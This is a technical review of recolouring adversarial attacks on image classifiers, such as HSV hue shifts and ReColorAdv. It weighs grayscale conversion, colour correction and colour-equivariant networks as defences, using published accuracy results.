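# Grayscale inputs, colour correction and colour-equivariant networks as defences against recolouring attacks

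## What is a recolouring attack, and what can a classifier do with colour?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and pass the results through many layers. Training adjusts the filters until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large collection of example images. Any pattern that helps predict the labels can end up in the filters. Colour often helps, because lemons are mostly yellow and frogs are mostly green or brown.

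In a recolouring attack, the attacker changes the colours of an image so that the classifier gives a wrong label while a person still sees the same object. For example, a person would find a purple horse odd but still recognise it as a horse.

Recolouring attacks produce adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's problem as follows. Given a classifier g and an image x, the attacker wants a second image x′ such that g(x′) ≠ g(x) and x′ belongs to the set of altered images that the threat model permits. The second condition is needed because without it the attacker could simply replace a photograph of a frog with one of a truck.

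In the most common threat model, which is additive, the attacker adds a separate small number to every pixel value, and a cap limits the size of the changes, often to a few 255ths of the full range. Recolouring attacks are not bound by such caps. Turning a pure red pixel green moves two of its three values across the whole range, yet every outline in the picture stays where it was. Researchers therefore class recolouring as an "unrestricted" attack. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) formally defines unrestricted attacks by three conditions: people give the altered image the same label as the original, the model classifies the original correctly but the altered image incorrectly, and people rate the altered image as about as genuine as an untouched one. A recolouring attack, as the term is used here, has to meet only the first two, so people may well notice that someone has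 tampered with the colours.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its learned parameters, and can compute how to change the image to do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including any processing of the image before it reaches the network. This report refers throughout to clean accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under a stated attack.

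### Ways of writing down a colour

Cameras and screens use RGB, which gives each pixel an amount of red, green and blue. Classifiers usually take RGB too. RGB is convenient for hardware, but it is awkward for the attacks and defences in this report because all three numbers mix brightness and colour. Laidlaw and Feizi also point out that the distance between two colours in RGB corresponds poorly to how different they look.

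YCbCr pulls brightness out. Its first number is luma, a weighted sum of the channels, and OpenCV's *Color conversions*, the reference page of a widely used computer-vision library, gives the formula:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The other two numbers are the chroma, the colour information apart from brightness. Ignoring a constant offset, they are Cr = 0.713(R − Y) and Cb = 0.564(B − Y). In a grey pixel, R, G and B are equal, so Y has the same value and both chroma numbers are zero. Grayscale conversion keeps Y and discards the chroma.

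HSV describes a colour with three separate numbers for hue, saturation and value. Hue is the colour's position on a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, with zero meaning grey. Value is the largest of R, G and B, which is a rough measure of brightness.

CIELUV, a standard colour space of the International Commission on Illumination, describes each colour by its lightness, L, and two chroma coordinates, u and v. Its designers spaced the colours so that the straight-line distance between two of them roughly matches the difference a person perceives. Lightness comes from another weighted sum of red, green and blue, followed by a cube root for all but the darkest colours.

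Three of these systems have a number for brightness, and the three numbers differ. The OpenCV formulas give the following values for fully saturated colours and white.

| Colour | Value (HSV), 0 to 1 | Luma (YCbCr), 0 to 1 | Lightness (CIELUV), 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.299 | 53 |
| Green | 1 | 0.587 | 88 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.114 | 32 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.886 | 97 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 100 |

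Whether a change of hue also changes brightness depends on how brightness is defined. All five colours have the same value in HSV. An edit that keeps value fixed can turn blue into yellow, which changes the pixel from nearly black to nearly white in a grayscale copy of the picture.

### One attack in full

The simplest recolouring attack, still a reference point, is the HSV-based attack in Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018). They wanted to find an image that people would see as the same object as the original but that the classifier would label differently. Because nobody can write human vision as an equation, they relied instead on psychology experiments on "shape bias", which indicate that people name unfamiliar objects by shape more than by other features. They argued that if the brightness pattern contains the shape, an edit that leaves value (the brightness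 channel) unchanged also leaves the object recognisable.

Changing hue and saturation freely at each pixel would meet that condition but produce coloured noise. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore required every pixel to shift by the same amount. The whole attack comes down to two numbers, a hue shift δH and a saturation shift δS:

- minimise |δS|
- new hue = (old hue + δH) mod 1
- new saturation = old saturation + δS, clipped to the range 0 to 1
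- new value = old value
- the classifier's label for the new image differs from its label for the old one

Hue lies on a circle, so shifted values wrap around, while saturation has a minimum and a maximum, so the attack clips it to that range. The attack aims for a small δS because large saturation shifts make a picture look washed out or garish, but it puts no penalty on the hue shift.

The attack tries to solve this by random guessing, with up to N trials numbered from i = 0. Each trial draws δH at random from the full hue circle and δS at random between −i/N and i/N, applies both to the original image, and runs the classifier. The attack stops at the first wrong label. The saturation range starts at zero and widens slowly, so the first trial is a pure hue shift and the search tends to find mild edits before harsh ones, though it does not necessarily find the smallest δS. The attacker needs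 only the classifier's predicted labels, not gradients or any other knowledge of the network.

Hosseini and Poovendran ran it with N = 1000 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. They attacked three networks: an ordinary VGG16, which is a standard convolutional design; a network by Madry and colleagues, whose training included worst-case additive changes; and a VGG16 that they trained on both original and randomly colour-shifted images. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

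| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 with colour-shifted training images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The result in the second row surprised people in 2018. Madry and colleagues had the best defence of the time against small additive changes, but it gave almost no protection against recolouring. Their training covered a small neighbourhood around each image, and a recoloured image lies far outside it.

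As the third row shows, training on the attacker's own kind of change helps a great deal but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The network was trained on random shifts of every size the attack can produce, yet the attack still fooled it on nearly a quarter of the images it had classified correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that the gain would carry over to other kinds of change.

A single random hue shift made the ordinary VGG16 misclassify a little over 14% of images; its other failures took repeated guessing. A classifier can handle most hue shifts of a picture and still fail on one, which is all an attacker needs, so average accuracy over random shifts can overstate accuracy under attack. The same caution applies to *The Shape of Events* (2026), which reports the accuracy of nine models at ten fixed hue angles on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each figure covers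 the whole set of images at one angle. If an attacker picks the worst angle for each image, accuracy can be no higher than the lowest of these figures, and it may be far lower.

The 2018 experiments did not test how good their stand-in for human vision was. *ColorFool* (2020), which introduced a rival attack, objected that even small shifts in HSV can give visibly unnatural colours. Fazlija and colleagues later asked 74 participants to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged 0.921 and recoloured ones −1.063, which suggests that people notice the recolouring. But the participants judged only whether an image was genuine and did not name the object in it, so the ratings don't show whether people can still recognise objects after recolouring.

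In the same study the attack succeeded on only 14.2% of images, again with 1,000 trials. The test differed too much from the 2018 one for the lower rate to show progress. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a different network (a ResNet-50 trained against additive changes of up to 4/255), used ImageNet photographs, and kept only those that this network had classified correctly with the highest confidence, which are presumably the hardest to make it misclassify.

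### Three kinds of recolouring

The 2018 attack can do little more than shift every pixel's hue by one amount and its saturation by another. Other attacks have more freedom to change colours, and the best way to sort them is by how much freedom they have. Here c is the colour of a pixel and p is its position in the image.

A recolouring attack can apply **one shift to the whole image**, changing every colour c to c + s with the same s everywhere. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack does this, except where it clips saturation.

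**A recolouring attack can apply one function f to every colour**, so that colour c becomes f(c). The function can treat colours differently, for example by lightening reds and leaving blues unchanged. Pixels that start with the same colour must still match afterwards, wherever they are in the image, which keeps the boundaries and shading of objects largely intact. Laidlaw and Feizi call this a functional threat model and built the attack ReColorAdv on it. They limit how far f can move any colour and require it to move similar colours in similar directions.

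**Changes that vary by location** turn a colour c at location p into f(c, p), so two pixels of the same colour can become different colours. Examples are ColorFool, which recolours chosen regions without changing lightness, and cAdv, which runs parts of the picture through a colourisation network.

Suppose an image shows a red car in front of a barn of exactly the same red, under a blue sky. A single hue shift changes the hues of the car, barn and sky by the same amount. A function that maps each colour to a new one can turn the car and barn orange and leave the sky blue. Only an attack that varies by location can turn the car orange and leave the barn red.

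Each kind of recolouring includes the one before it, since a uniform shift is a simple function of colour, and a function of colour is a location-dependent change in which location has no effect. An attacker with more freedom can therefore do at least as much damage, provided the limits on the size of the change are no tighter. A defence against uniform shifts does not necessarily protect against the other two kinds.

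### Invariance and equivariance

What could a network do with colour that would make it harder to attack? Two properties matter, and their names are easy to confuse. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, define both for a layer Φ, which turns an image x into a set of features. Let T be a change to the image, such as a hue shift. The layer is equivariant to a set of such changes if, for each T in the set, there is a matching operation T′ on the features with

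Φ(T(x)) = T′(Φ(x)) for every image x.

Recolouring the image and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then rearranging them in a known way. Invariance is the special case where T′ does nothing:

Φ(T(x)) = Φ(x) for every image x.

Suppose x is a photograph of a red car and T is a hue shift of 120 degrees, which turns red into green. An invariant layer produces identical features for the red car and the green one, so later layers cannot distinguish them. This is useful for recognising cars, but it makes it impossible to identify which one is red.

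An equivariant layer, by contrast, might have a filter that responds to red doors and two copies of that filter with the hue turned by 120 and 240 degrees, for green and blue doors. (The layer that computes one copy of the features per hue shift is called the lifting layer.) If the red car gives the responses 9, 1, 1, the green car gives 1, 9, 1. The operation T′ moves the responses along by one place. The size of the largest response shows that there is a door, and its position shows the door's colour. If a later layer keeps only the largest of the three responses, it gets 9 for both cars, and from there on the network is invariant to these three hue shifts.

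Equivariance alone does not guarantee that the label stays the same when the colour changes. A network with equivariant layers can still call the red car a car and the green car a frog if its last layers use the position. Equivariance does let the network apply anything it learns about the shape of red doors to green ones.

The formal theory also requires the set of changes to be a group, which means roughly that doing two changes in a row gives another change in the set and that every change can be undone. Hue shifts qualify because hue is a circle. Saturation shifts are harder to fit because clipping can push two colours of different saturation to the same maximum, and no later shift can separate them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, identify this as the reason an earlier network was exactly equivariant to hue but only approximately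 equivariant to saturation and luminance.

### What invariance guarantees

Exact invariance to the changes an attacker can make guarantees robustness to them. Let A be the set of changes that the threat model permits, and suppose the classifier f satisfies f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every T in A. Then every image that f labels correctly stays correct under any change in A, so robust accuracy under A equals clean accuracy. This holds even if the attacker has white-box access or a better search method. Training on recoloured images does not guarantee this, as the 69.1% above illustrates.

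The guarantee makes a classifier's accuracy the same with and without an attack, but it doesn't make that accuracy high. A program that answers "frog" to every image is invariant to every change, and it scores 10% on CIFAR10 with or without an attacker because the ten classes are equally common.

The guarantee also covers only the set A, which is easy to specify incorrectly. A classifier that uses only luma is exactly invariant to any recolouring that preserves luma. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack preserves value rather than luma, so when it turns a pure red pixel green, the luma rises from 0.299 to 0.587. The grayscale picture changes and the guarantee does not apply, even though the attack seems to alter only the colour. How much the attack can still harm the classifier has to be measured by experiment.

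A network with three hue copies has a similar gap. Taking the largest response makes it invariant to hue rotations of 120 and 240 degrees, but an attacker can choose 60 or 47. Adding more copies makes the gaps between covered angles smaller but doesn't remove them. Even at the covered angles, the invariance may be only approximate, because Lengyel and colleagues shift hue by rotating RGB values. This can push a colour outside the range a pixel can hold, and the program then has to bring it back into range. They found the practical effects to be limited on ordinary test images, which is weaker assurance than a proof that holds against an attacker searching for exceptions.

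The defence does not cover changes outside A. If an attacker can also alter brightness or texture, or recolour only some regions of the image, the only protection is whatever robustness the network happens to have.

### Three families of defence

Defences that alter a classifier's access to colour fall into three families. The bluntest converts every image to grayscale, or another colour-free form, before the network receives it. Yang and colleagues describe this as a popular heuristic. The second corrects the colours first, for instance by estimating the colour of the light in the scene and removing its effect (colour constancy, or white balance in a camera), so that differently tinted versions of a picture look alike when they reach the network. The third changes the network itself by sharing filters across hues, like the three door filters, which keeps colour information in an orderly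 form that later layers can use or discard.

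## How much accuracy is lost when colour is removed, and on which classes?

Researchers measure how much accuracy a classifier loses without colour in two ways. They can train a network on colour photographs and test it on grayscale copies, or they can use grayscale images from the start, for both training and testing. It is easy to quote the figure from one method when the other is relevant.

Testing a colour-trained network on grayscale images removes the colour information and also gives the network a kind of image absent from its training data. Most networks expect three channels, so the tester copies the luma into all three. A filter that subtracts green from red, which would help to find ripe fruit among leaves, then outputs zero everywhere, and the layers that rely on it receive no signal from it. A network trained on grayscale images can use the same parameters to detect an edge or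 a texture instead, so its drop in accuracy is a much closer measure of the information that colour carried.

The accuracy lost depends on whether the defender can retrain the classifier on grayscale images. The loss appears to be a good deal smaller with retraining than when grayscale images are fed to an existing colour-trained network.

### Testing colour-trained networks on grayscale images

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) report one of the largest losses on record in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*. They tested VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, on a subset of ImageNet photographs, first in colour and then in grayscale. Top-1 error, the share of images where the network's first choice is wrong, rose from 27.50% to 51.12%, which means top-1 accuracy fell by about a third. Top-5 error, the share where the correct label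 is not among the network's five best guesses, rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. Rafegas and colleagues called the experiment preliminary. They mainly studied the network's individual neurons, and that work led them to reject the belief, which they saw as common in computer vision, that colour is dispensable.

The study of neurons also helps to explain why the loss was so large. They wanted to know which neurons (units that each respond to one kind of pattern) care about colour. For each neuron they collected up to 100 image patches that activated it most strongly and averaged them, giving more weight to stronger responses. If a neuron responds to red things of many shapes, the average is a red blur. If it responds to wheels on vehicles of every colour, the colours cancel and the average comes out greyish. They then found the main direction v in which the colours of the averaged patch vary, and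 measured its angle to the axis b that runs from black to white:

colour selectivity = (angle between b and v, in degrees) / 90

A neuron that ignores colour scores near 0, and one that responds strongly to a particular colour scores near 1. Most of the colour-selective neurons were in the early layers, but Rafegas and colleagues found some at every level of the network, including one in the fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms. Removing colour therefore removes part of the input to almost everything after the early layers.

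Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) report a much smaller loss in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They tested three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and three human observers. Each observer saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then picked one of 16 categories. Grayscale conversion lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.81 percentage points on average and the observers' by 1.88 points. Only the networks' average loss was statistically significant. However, some observers coped better than others, and three people (one of whom co-wrote the study) are too few to rule out a small effect in humans.

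The difference between a loss of nearly 24 points in one experiment and under 5 in another is probably due more to the choice of categories than to the different networks. The experiment with the smaller loss used 16 categories, which were knife, bicycle, bear, truck, airplane, clock, boat, car, keyboard, oven, cat, bird, elephant, chair, bottle and dog. None of them is a food or is defined by its colour. They are also broad, so a network that confuses two breeds of dog in grayscale is still marked correct for "dog", whereas ImageNet would count the confusion as an error.

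A recolouring attack must, by definition, leave people still seeing the same object. The human result is encouraging for this definition, because people hardly need colour to recognise objects in at least these 16 categories. However, the experiment did not test wrongly coloured objects, and a wrong colour is harder to overlook than a missing one.

All of these networks are now outdated. More recent figures come from *The Shape of Events*, published in September 2026, which compares versions of ResNet-34 on the full ImageNet validation set. Some versions learned by distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating a teacher network's output probabilities. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

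| How the ResNet-34 learned | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in grayscale | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.90% | 62.45% | 11.45 |
| With random noise added to images | 74.35% | 63.32% | 11.03 |
| With extra images whose textures were altered | 72.18% | 62.53% | 9.65 |
| Against small worst-case pixel changes | 66.02% | 49.50% | 16.52 |
| From a grayscale teacher | 74.60% | 69.51% | 5.09 |
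| From an event-camera teacher | 69.70% | 64.64% | 5.06 |

The ordinary network lost about half as many points as VGG-M had in 2017, but this is not evidence of progress, because the images and the training also differed. The result does show that grayscale conversion still hurts a conventional network on ImageNet. This network depends more on shades of grey than on colour. It scored 41.39% when every pixel was reduced to either black or white, and 10.83% on bare edge outlines.

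The adversarially trained network (fourth row) lost a quarter of its accuracy when colour was removed, the largest drop of any network. It also had the largest drop when the researchers rotated the hue of the images. This fits the 2018 finding that the best defence against small additive changes gave almost no protection from recolouring. *The Shape of Events* suggests that training against small pixel changes makes fine texture an unreliable clue, so the network may rely more on the remaining clues, including colour.

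The experiment did not isolate the cause of the adversarially trained network's dependence on colour. That network went through its training images 50 times, compared with 120 for the ordinary one. It was also trained without RandAugment, a set of random edits, some of them to colour, used to train the other networks. The lack of RandAugment may explain some of the network's dependence on colour. Whatever the cause, a defender should test the combination before adding grayscale conversion to an existing adversarially trained network.

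The network in the third row was trained on ImageNet and on a second copy of it in which style transfer had replaced the original textures, to make the network rely more on shape. When an image's shape and texture pointed to different classes, this network chose the class that matched the shape about twice as often as the ordinary network did (43% of the time against 21%). Yet the two networks are almost equally accurate on grayscale images, at 62.53% and 62.45%, so a network can rely more on shape and still depend on colour.

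ResNet-34 and all the other networks in these experiments are convolutional. *The Shape of Events* lists transformers, the design behind many of today's image classifiers and vision-language models, as future work. The results above don't show whether transformers lose more or less accuracy without colour.

### Training on grayscale from the start

The results differ when the network is trained on grayscale images from the start. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained ordinary residual networks on six datasets, once in colour and once in grayscale, as baselines for their own design. The table gives the error rates, with the spread across training runs in brackets.

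| Dataset | Trained in colour | Trained in grayscale | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.86% (1.14) | 8.45% (0.68) | +0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.00% (0.63) | 32.04% (0.66) | +0.04 |
| STL-10 | 18.59% (1.65) | 18.71% (1.47) | +0.12 |
| Caltech-101 | 32.68% (1.55) | 33.79% (3.09) | +1.11 |
| Stanford Cars | 25.41% (0.96) | 24.71% (0.93) | −0.70 |
| Oxford Pets | 31.52% (2.05) | 30.38% (0.35) | −1.14 |

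The grayscale network did slightly better on two of the six datasets. But every difference in the last column is smaller than the larger of the two spreads beside it, so both the gains and the losses are weak evidence of a real effect. Grayscale training probably lowered accuracy on these datasets by at most a point or so, and perhaps not at all.

Yang and colleagues describe the grayscale network as trained on grayscale images, but they don't specify the test images in either the table caption or the appendix. They probably used grayscale images, since a network trained only on images with three equal channels hasn't learned how to handle channels that differ. If they tested on colour images, the figures instead measure how well a grayscale-trained network handles colour.

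Laidlaw and Feizi report that grayscale lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 points, compared with 0.59 in the table. Variation between training runs is too small to explain the difference. The network design and the length of training are likely causes (Yang and colleagues used a 44-layer network and 300 passes through the data), but confirming either would require an experiment that changes one at a time. A cautious defender would plan for the larger loss.

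Networks may need little colour information to classify the Stanford Cars dataset, because its classes are car models and manufacturers sell most models in many colours. The dataset has 8,144 training images of 196 models, or about 42 per model. If most of a model's images happen to be red, a network can learn to associate red with that model and then misclassify a blue one. Training on grayscale images avoids this problem, as does colour jitter, which changes the colours at random during training. Yang and colleagues measured an error of 22.38% on Cars with jitter and 24.71% in grayscale, which suggests that a network can learn to ignore paint colour even when the images keep their colour.

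CIFAR-10 is an easy case for a different reason. Its ten classes are animals and vehicles, much like the 16 categories in the comparison with people, and none is defined by colour. Near-parity between grayscale and colour accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about datasets with classes such as lemons, where colour helps identify the object.

On ImageNet, which does include lemons, the student of the grayscale teacher in the earlier table scored 69.51% on grayscale images. Its training seems to have included grayscale images too, because the researchers converted the images in the branch of training where it imitated the teacher. The score is therefore a poor test of how a colour-trained network reacts to grayscale images, but it does show that a ResNet-34 can reach at least that accuracy on grayscale ImageNet.

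The ordinary network scored 73.90% in colour, so this result means a ResNet-34 retrained on grayscale images need lose no more than 4.4 points. The limit is 5.2 points under a stricter comparison, with a student that had a colour teacher and scored 74.72% in colour. Without retraining, the ordinary network lost 11.45 points. At least 7 of those came from unfamiliarity with grayscale images rather than from a lack of information in them.

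The same student scored 74.60% on colour images, almost identical to the score of the colour teacher's student, so learning to work without colour barely reduced its accuracy on them. A defender who converts every image to grayscale does not benefit from this, because the network then never sees colour.

### Which classes depend on colour

Removing colour reduces accuracy most on food classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) ran grayscale versions of the ImageNet validation images through a colour-trained GoogLeNet and sorted the results by groups of related classes. The largest drops were 67% for dishes, 60% for fruits and 43% for vegetables. The network mostly confused these images with classes outside the food groups, such as tableware, cookware, containers, fungus and fishes.

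The percentages from Alsallakh and colleagues are good evidence that food depends on colour far more than other groups do, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 60%. They report the drops as changes in group-level precision, which they define as the share of images labelled as, say, fruit that really are fruit. But the errors they describe are fruit images that the network labels as something else, which lower precision only indirectly, by leaving fewer correct answers among the images labelled as fruit. They also refer to the same drops simply as drops in accuracy.

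Alsallakh and colleagues found the four neurons in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet that mattered most for recognising strawberries. The most important responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the last to natural objects with a roughly triangular outline. In grayscale the red detector does not respond, and the network often misclassifies strawberries even though the dots, bumps and outline are still visible. Unripe strawberries cause the same failure in full colour. A recolouring attack that turned the berry blue would presumably also stop the red detector from responding.

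Vehicles, by contrast, lose little accuracy when colour is removed, which agrees with the Stanford Cars result. They come in so many colours that the network did not learn to rely on any.

The effect on animal classes is harder to predict. Alsallakh and colleagues found that shape and pose together were enough to separate birds, mammals and insects, while colour-detecting neurons tended to respond to classes scattered across the hierarchy. A network can therefore probably still recognise a bird in a grayscale image, but it may not be able to identify the species, because many species share an outline and differ in their plumage.

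There is some indirect evidence that removing colour lowers accuracy on birds. *The Shape of Events* took networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained only a new final layer on each of 19 other datasets. One of these networks had been trained with a teacher network whose only input was edge outlines, and it was among the least sensitive to hue. Its accuracy on birds was 2.1 points lower than the ordinary network's, its largest loss on any of the 19 datasets. It was 0.7 points lower on food and 0.1 points higher on flowers, which is surprising if recognising flowers depends heavily on colour.

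The results for the student of the event-camera teacher support the same conclusion. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so this teacher also provided no colour information. Across the 19 datasets, the student performed worst relative to the ordinary network on food, followed by pet breeds, stained tissue samples, birds and satellite photographs. Its relative performance was best on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and handwritten digits, and the last two have no colour. Flowers ranked in the middle.

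These rankings are only suggestive. The test images were in colour, and the frozen networks could still detect some of it. Both students had also learned to rely less on texture, which, like colour, matters for recognising fur and food, so the results can't be attributed to colour alone.

Researchers can also ask whether colour mattered for a single picture. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that keeps the network's answer unchanged. It multiplies the image by a mask m of numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the mask that minimises

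φ + λ · (sum of all entries of m)

where φ measures how far the network's answer has moved from the original, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. The useful feature here is that the mask has a separate entry for red, green and blue at every pixel. If the network needs the red of a strawberry but not the green or blue, the mask can keep the one and delete the others. One of Wagner and colleagues' stated aims was to uncover colour bias in training data, the kind that a few dozen mostly red cars could cause.

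### Why an average hides the losses

Overall accuracy is a weighted average over the classes. If class k makes up a share w_k of the test images and its accuracy falls by d_k points, then

overall loss = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_n d_n

On a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, each class has a weight of 0.001 in the overall accuracy. If accuracy falls by 60 points on each of ten kinds of fruit and nothing else changes, the classifier becomes close to useless for those fruits, but overall accuracy falls by only 10 × 0.001 × 60 = 0.6 points. That is about the same as the difference on CIFAR-10 that was within the variation between training runs.

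Some of the d_k can also be negative, because removing colour raises accuracy on classes where colour had caused errors, as it might with cars. These gains offset losses on other classes in the sum, so overall accuracy can stay the same even when some classes lose a lot.

The average loss over broad categories can be very different from the loss on a particular class. GoogLeNet was one of the three networks that lost an average of 4.81 points over 16 broad categories, but when Alsallakh and colleagues looked at food alone, the same design's results on fruit fell by 60%.

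Even the average accuracy for a single class can mislead. The ImageNet class "mushroom" contains several visually distinct kinds, including red ones, and GoogLeNet responds to different kinds with different sets of neurons. Converting the images to grayscale could stop a network from recognising red mushrooms without affecting its accuracy on brown ones. The class average would then show a moderate loss, which would be too small for the red mushrooms and too large for the brown ones.

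Retraining on grayscale images should recover accuracy on some of these classes, since the drops for food come from a network trained on colour images. But the 4.4-point limit for a retrained ResNet-34 is an average, so some classes could still lose far more. With 1,000 equally common classes, an average loss of 4.4 points could come from 73 classes losing 60 points each.

Changing chroma alone cannot alter a luma-only classifier's predictions, so it cannot lower accuracy on any class. This protection is useful for trucks, which the classifier still recognises in grayscale, but has little value for a class that it can no longer recognise without colour.

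## Does converting images to grayscale stop recolouring attacks?

Grayscale conversion stops a recolouring attack only if the attack leaves luma alone. Because luma is a weighted sum, changes of ΔR, ΔG and ΔB to a pixel disappear from the grayscale copy exactly when

0.299ΔR + 0.587ΔG + 0.114ΔB = 0

Converting an image to grayscale removes colour changes that leave brightness the same, but any other recolouring still appears as a change in brightness. A colour can vary in three independent directions, and the conversion removes variation in two of them.

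A pixel with the values (200, 50, 50) is a fairly strong red. Its luma is 0.299 × 200 + 0.587 × 50 + 0.114 × 50 = 94.9. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns it into (50, 200, 50), a green with a luma of 138.1. The HSV value stays at 200, but the pixel becomes 43 levels lighter in the grayscale copy, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker had picked a darker green, (50, 126, 50), the luma would have been 94.6. Both that and the original red's luma round to 95, so the classifier would have received the same input as before.

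A hue shift also changes the grayscale levels of different colours by different amounts, so it can reverse the contrast between an object and its background. Suppose the red pixel belongs to an object on a green background of (50, 200, 50). In grayscale, the object is 43 levels darker than the background. The same hue shift turns the object green and the background blue, (50, 50, 200), with a luma of 67.1, so the object is now 71 levels lighter than the background. Pale colours change much less. The shift adds less than 6 levels to a washed-out pink of (200, 180, 180), and greys don't change at all.

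So a hue shift still changes what a grayscale classifier receives, whereas an attack confined to chroma mostly does not. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) introduced an attack of that type and named grayscale conversion as a possible defence, though one that lowers accuracy on clean images. The main experiment on whether the leftover brightness changes are enough to fool a network used ReColorAdv.

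### How ReColorAdv works

ReColorAdv recolours every pixel with a single function f. To search for a damaging f, the attacker has to describe it with a finite list of numbers. Laidlaw and Feizi rescale each colour coordinate to run from 0 to 1, lay a regular grid of points through the colour space, and store a new colour for each point. Their RGB grid has 25 steps in each direction. Their CIELUV grid has 16 steps in lightness and 32 in each chroma coordinate, or 16,384 points in all. They kept the lightness grid coarse because a finer one sometimes recoloured light and dark shades very differently, for instance by making the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

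Most colours in a picture fall between grid points, so the attack uses trilinear interpolation to work out their new values. It finds the eight grid points that form a box around the colour and averages their new colours, giving more weight to the nearer corners. For a colour a quarter of the way across the box along each axis, the nearest corner gets a weight of (3/4)³, or 42%, and the opposite corner gets (1/4)³, or under 2%.

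Two restrictions are meant to keep the result looking natural. A hard bound limits how far f can move each coordinate at the grid points: 0.1 in RGB, which is about 25/255, and 0.06 in CIELUV. There is also a smoothness penalty, which compares the shifts at each pair of neighbouring grid points and adds up the differences. Lightening greens while darkening yellow-greens would therefore cost the attacker a lot. The attack looks for the f within the bounds that minimises

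classification loss + 0.05 × smoothness penalty

The classification loss is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, or zero once another class has overtaken. (The formula in print has the two scores the other way round, which would reward correct answers. It is presumably a slip, given how well the attack works.)

The search is a form of gradient descent. At each step the attack recolours the image, runs the classifier, and computes how a small change in each stored colour would affect the total. It then shifts all the stored colours in the direction that lowers the total and clips any that exceed the bound. In the main experiments the attack took 300 such steps and kept the recolouring with the lowest loss. The attack requires white-box access. Putting a grayscale conversion in front of the network doesn't block the search, because the conversion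 is a weighted sum, and its gradient is trivial to compute.

### The 2019 grayscale test

Laidlaw and Feizi considered grayscale conversion an obvious countermeasure and tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained two ResNet-32 networks that convert every image to grayscale before classifying it. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which the CIELUV version of the attack was applied to half the images in each batch. The table compares them with networks that kept colour.

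| Network | Clean accuracy | Under ReColorAdv in RGB | Under ReColorAdv in CIELUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ordinary training | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Grayscale, ordinary training | 88.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Colour, trained against ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% |
| Grayscale, trained against ReColorAdv | 85.8% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
| Colour, trained against additive changes | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% |

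Without adversarial training, grayscale conversion raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the CIELUV attack and lowered it by 0.6 points under the RGB attack. A classifier that is right 3% or 4% of the time does worse than guessing, so neither difference matters in practice. The gain under the CIELUV attack seems real, since it appeared again when the attack ran for only 100 steps (6.0% accuracy with grayscale conversion and 4.4% without it), but it is too small to be a useful defence.

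With adversarial training, converting images to grayscale lowered accuracy. The grayscale network was 2.9 points behind the colour network on clean images and 6.9 points behind under the CIELUV attack. Its lower clean accuracy can't explain all of the gap under attack, because it kept only 45% of that accuracy when attacked, compared with 52% for the colour network.

The last row counts most against grayscale conversion. That network was trained only on additive changes of up to 8/255, not on recolouring, yet it scored nearly 12 points higher than the grayscale network that had trained on the same recolouring attack. Its clean accuracy was only one point lower. The same kind of training gave almost no protection from hue shifts in 2018, but ReColorAdv's changes are much smaller, with an RGB bound only about three times the additive cap.

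### Why a little brightness is enough

A bound of 0.06 on lightness allows a change of 6 units on CIELUV's 0-to-100 scale. Under the standard conversion for screen colours, a mid-grey pixel of 128 can then take any value from about 113 to 143. That is nearly twice the range of the additive attack in the same experiments, which cut the ordinary grayscale network's accuracy to 0.0%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the additive attack can change each pixel separately, unlike ReColorAdv, but it still shows how small a change in brightness an undefended network can tolerate.

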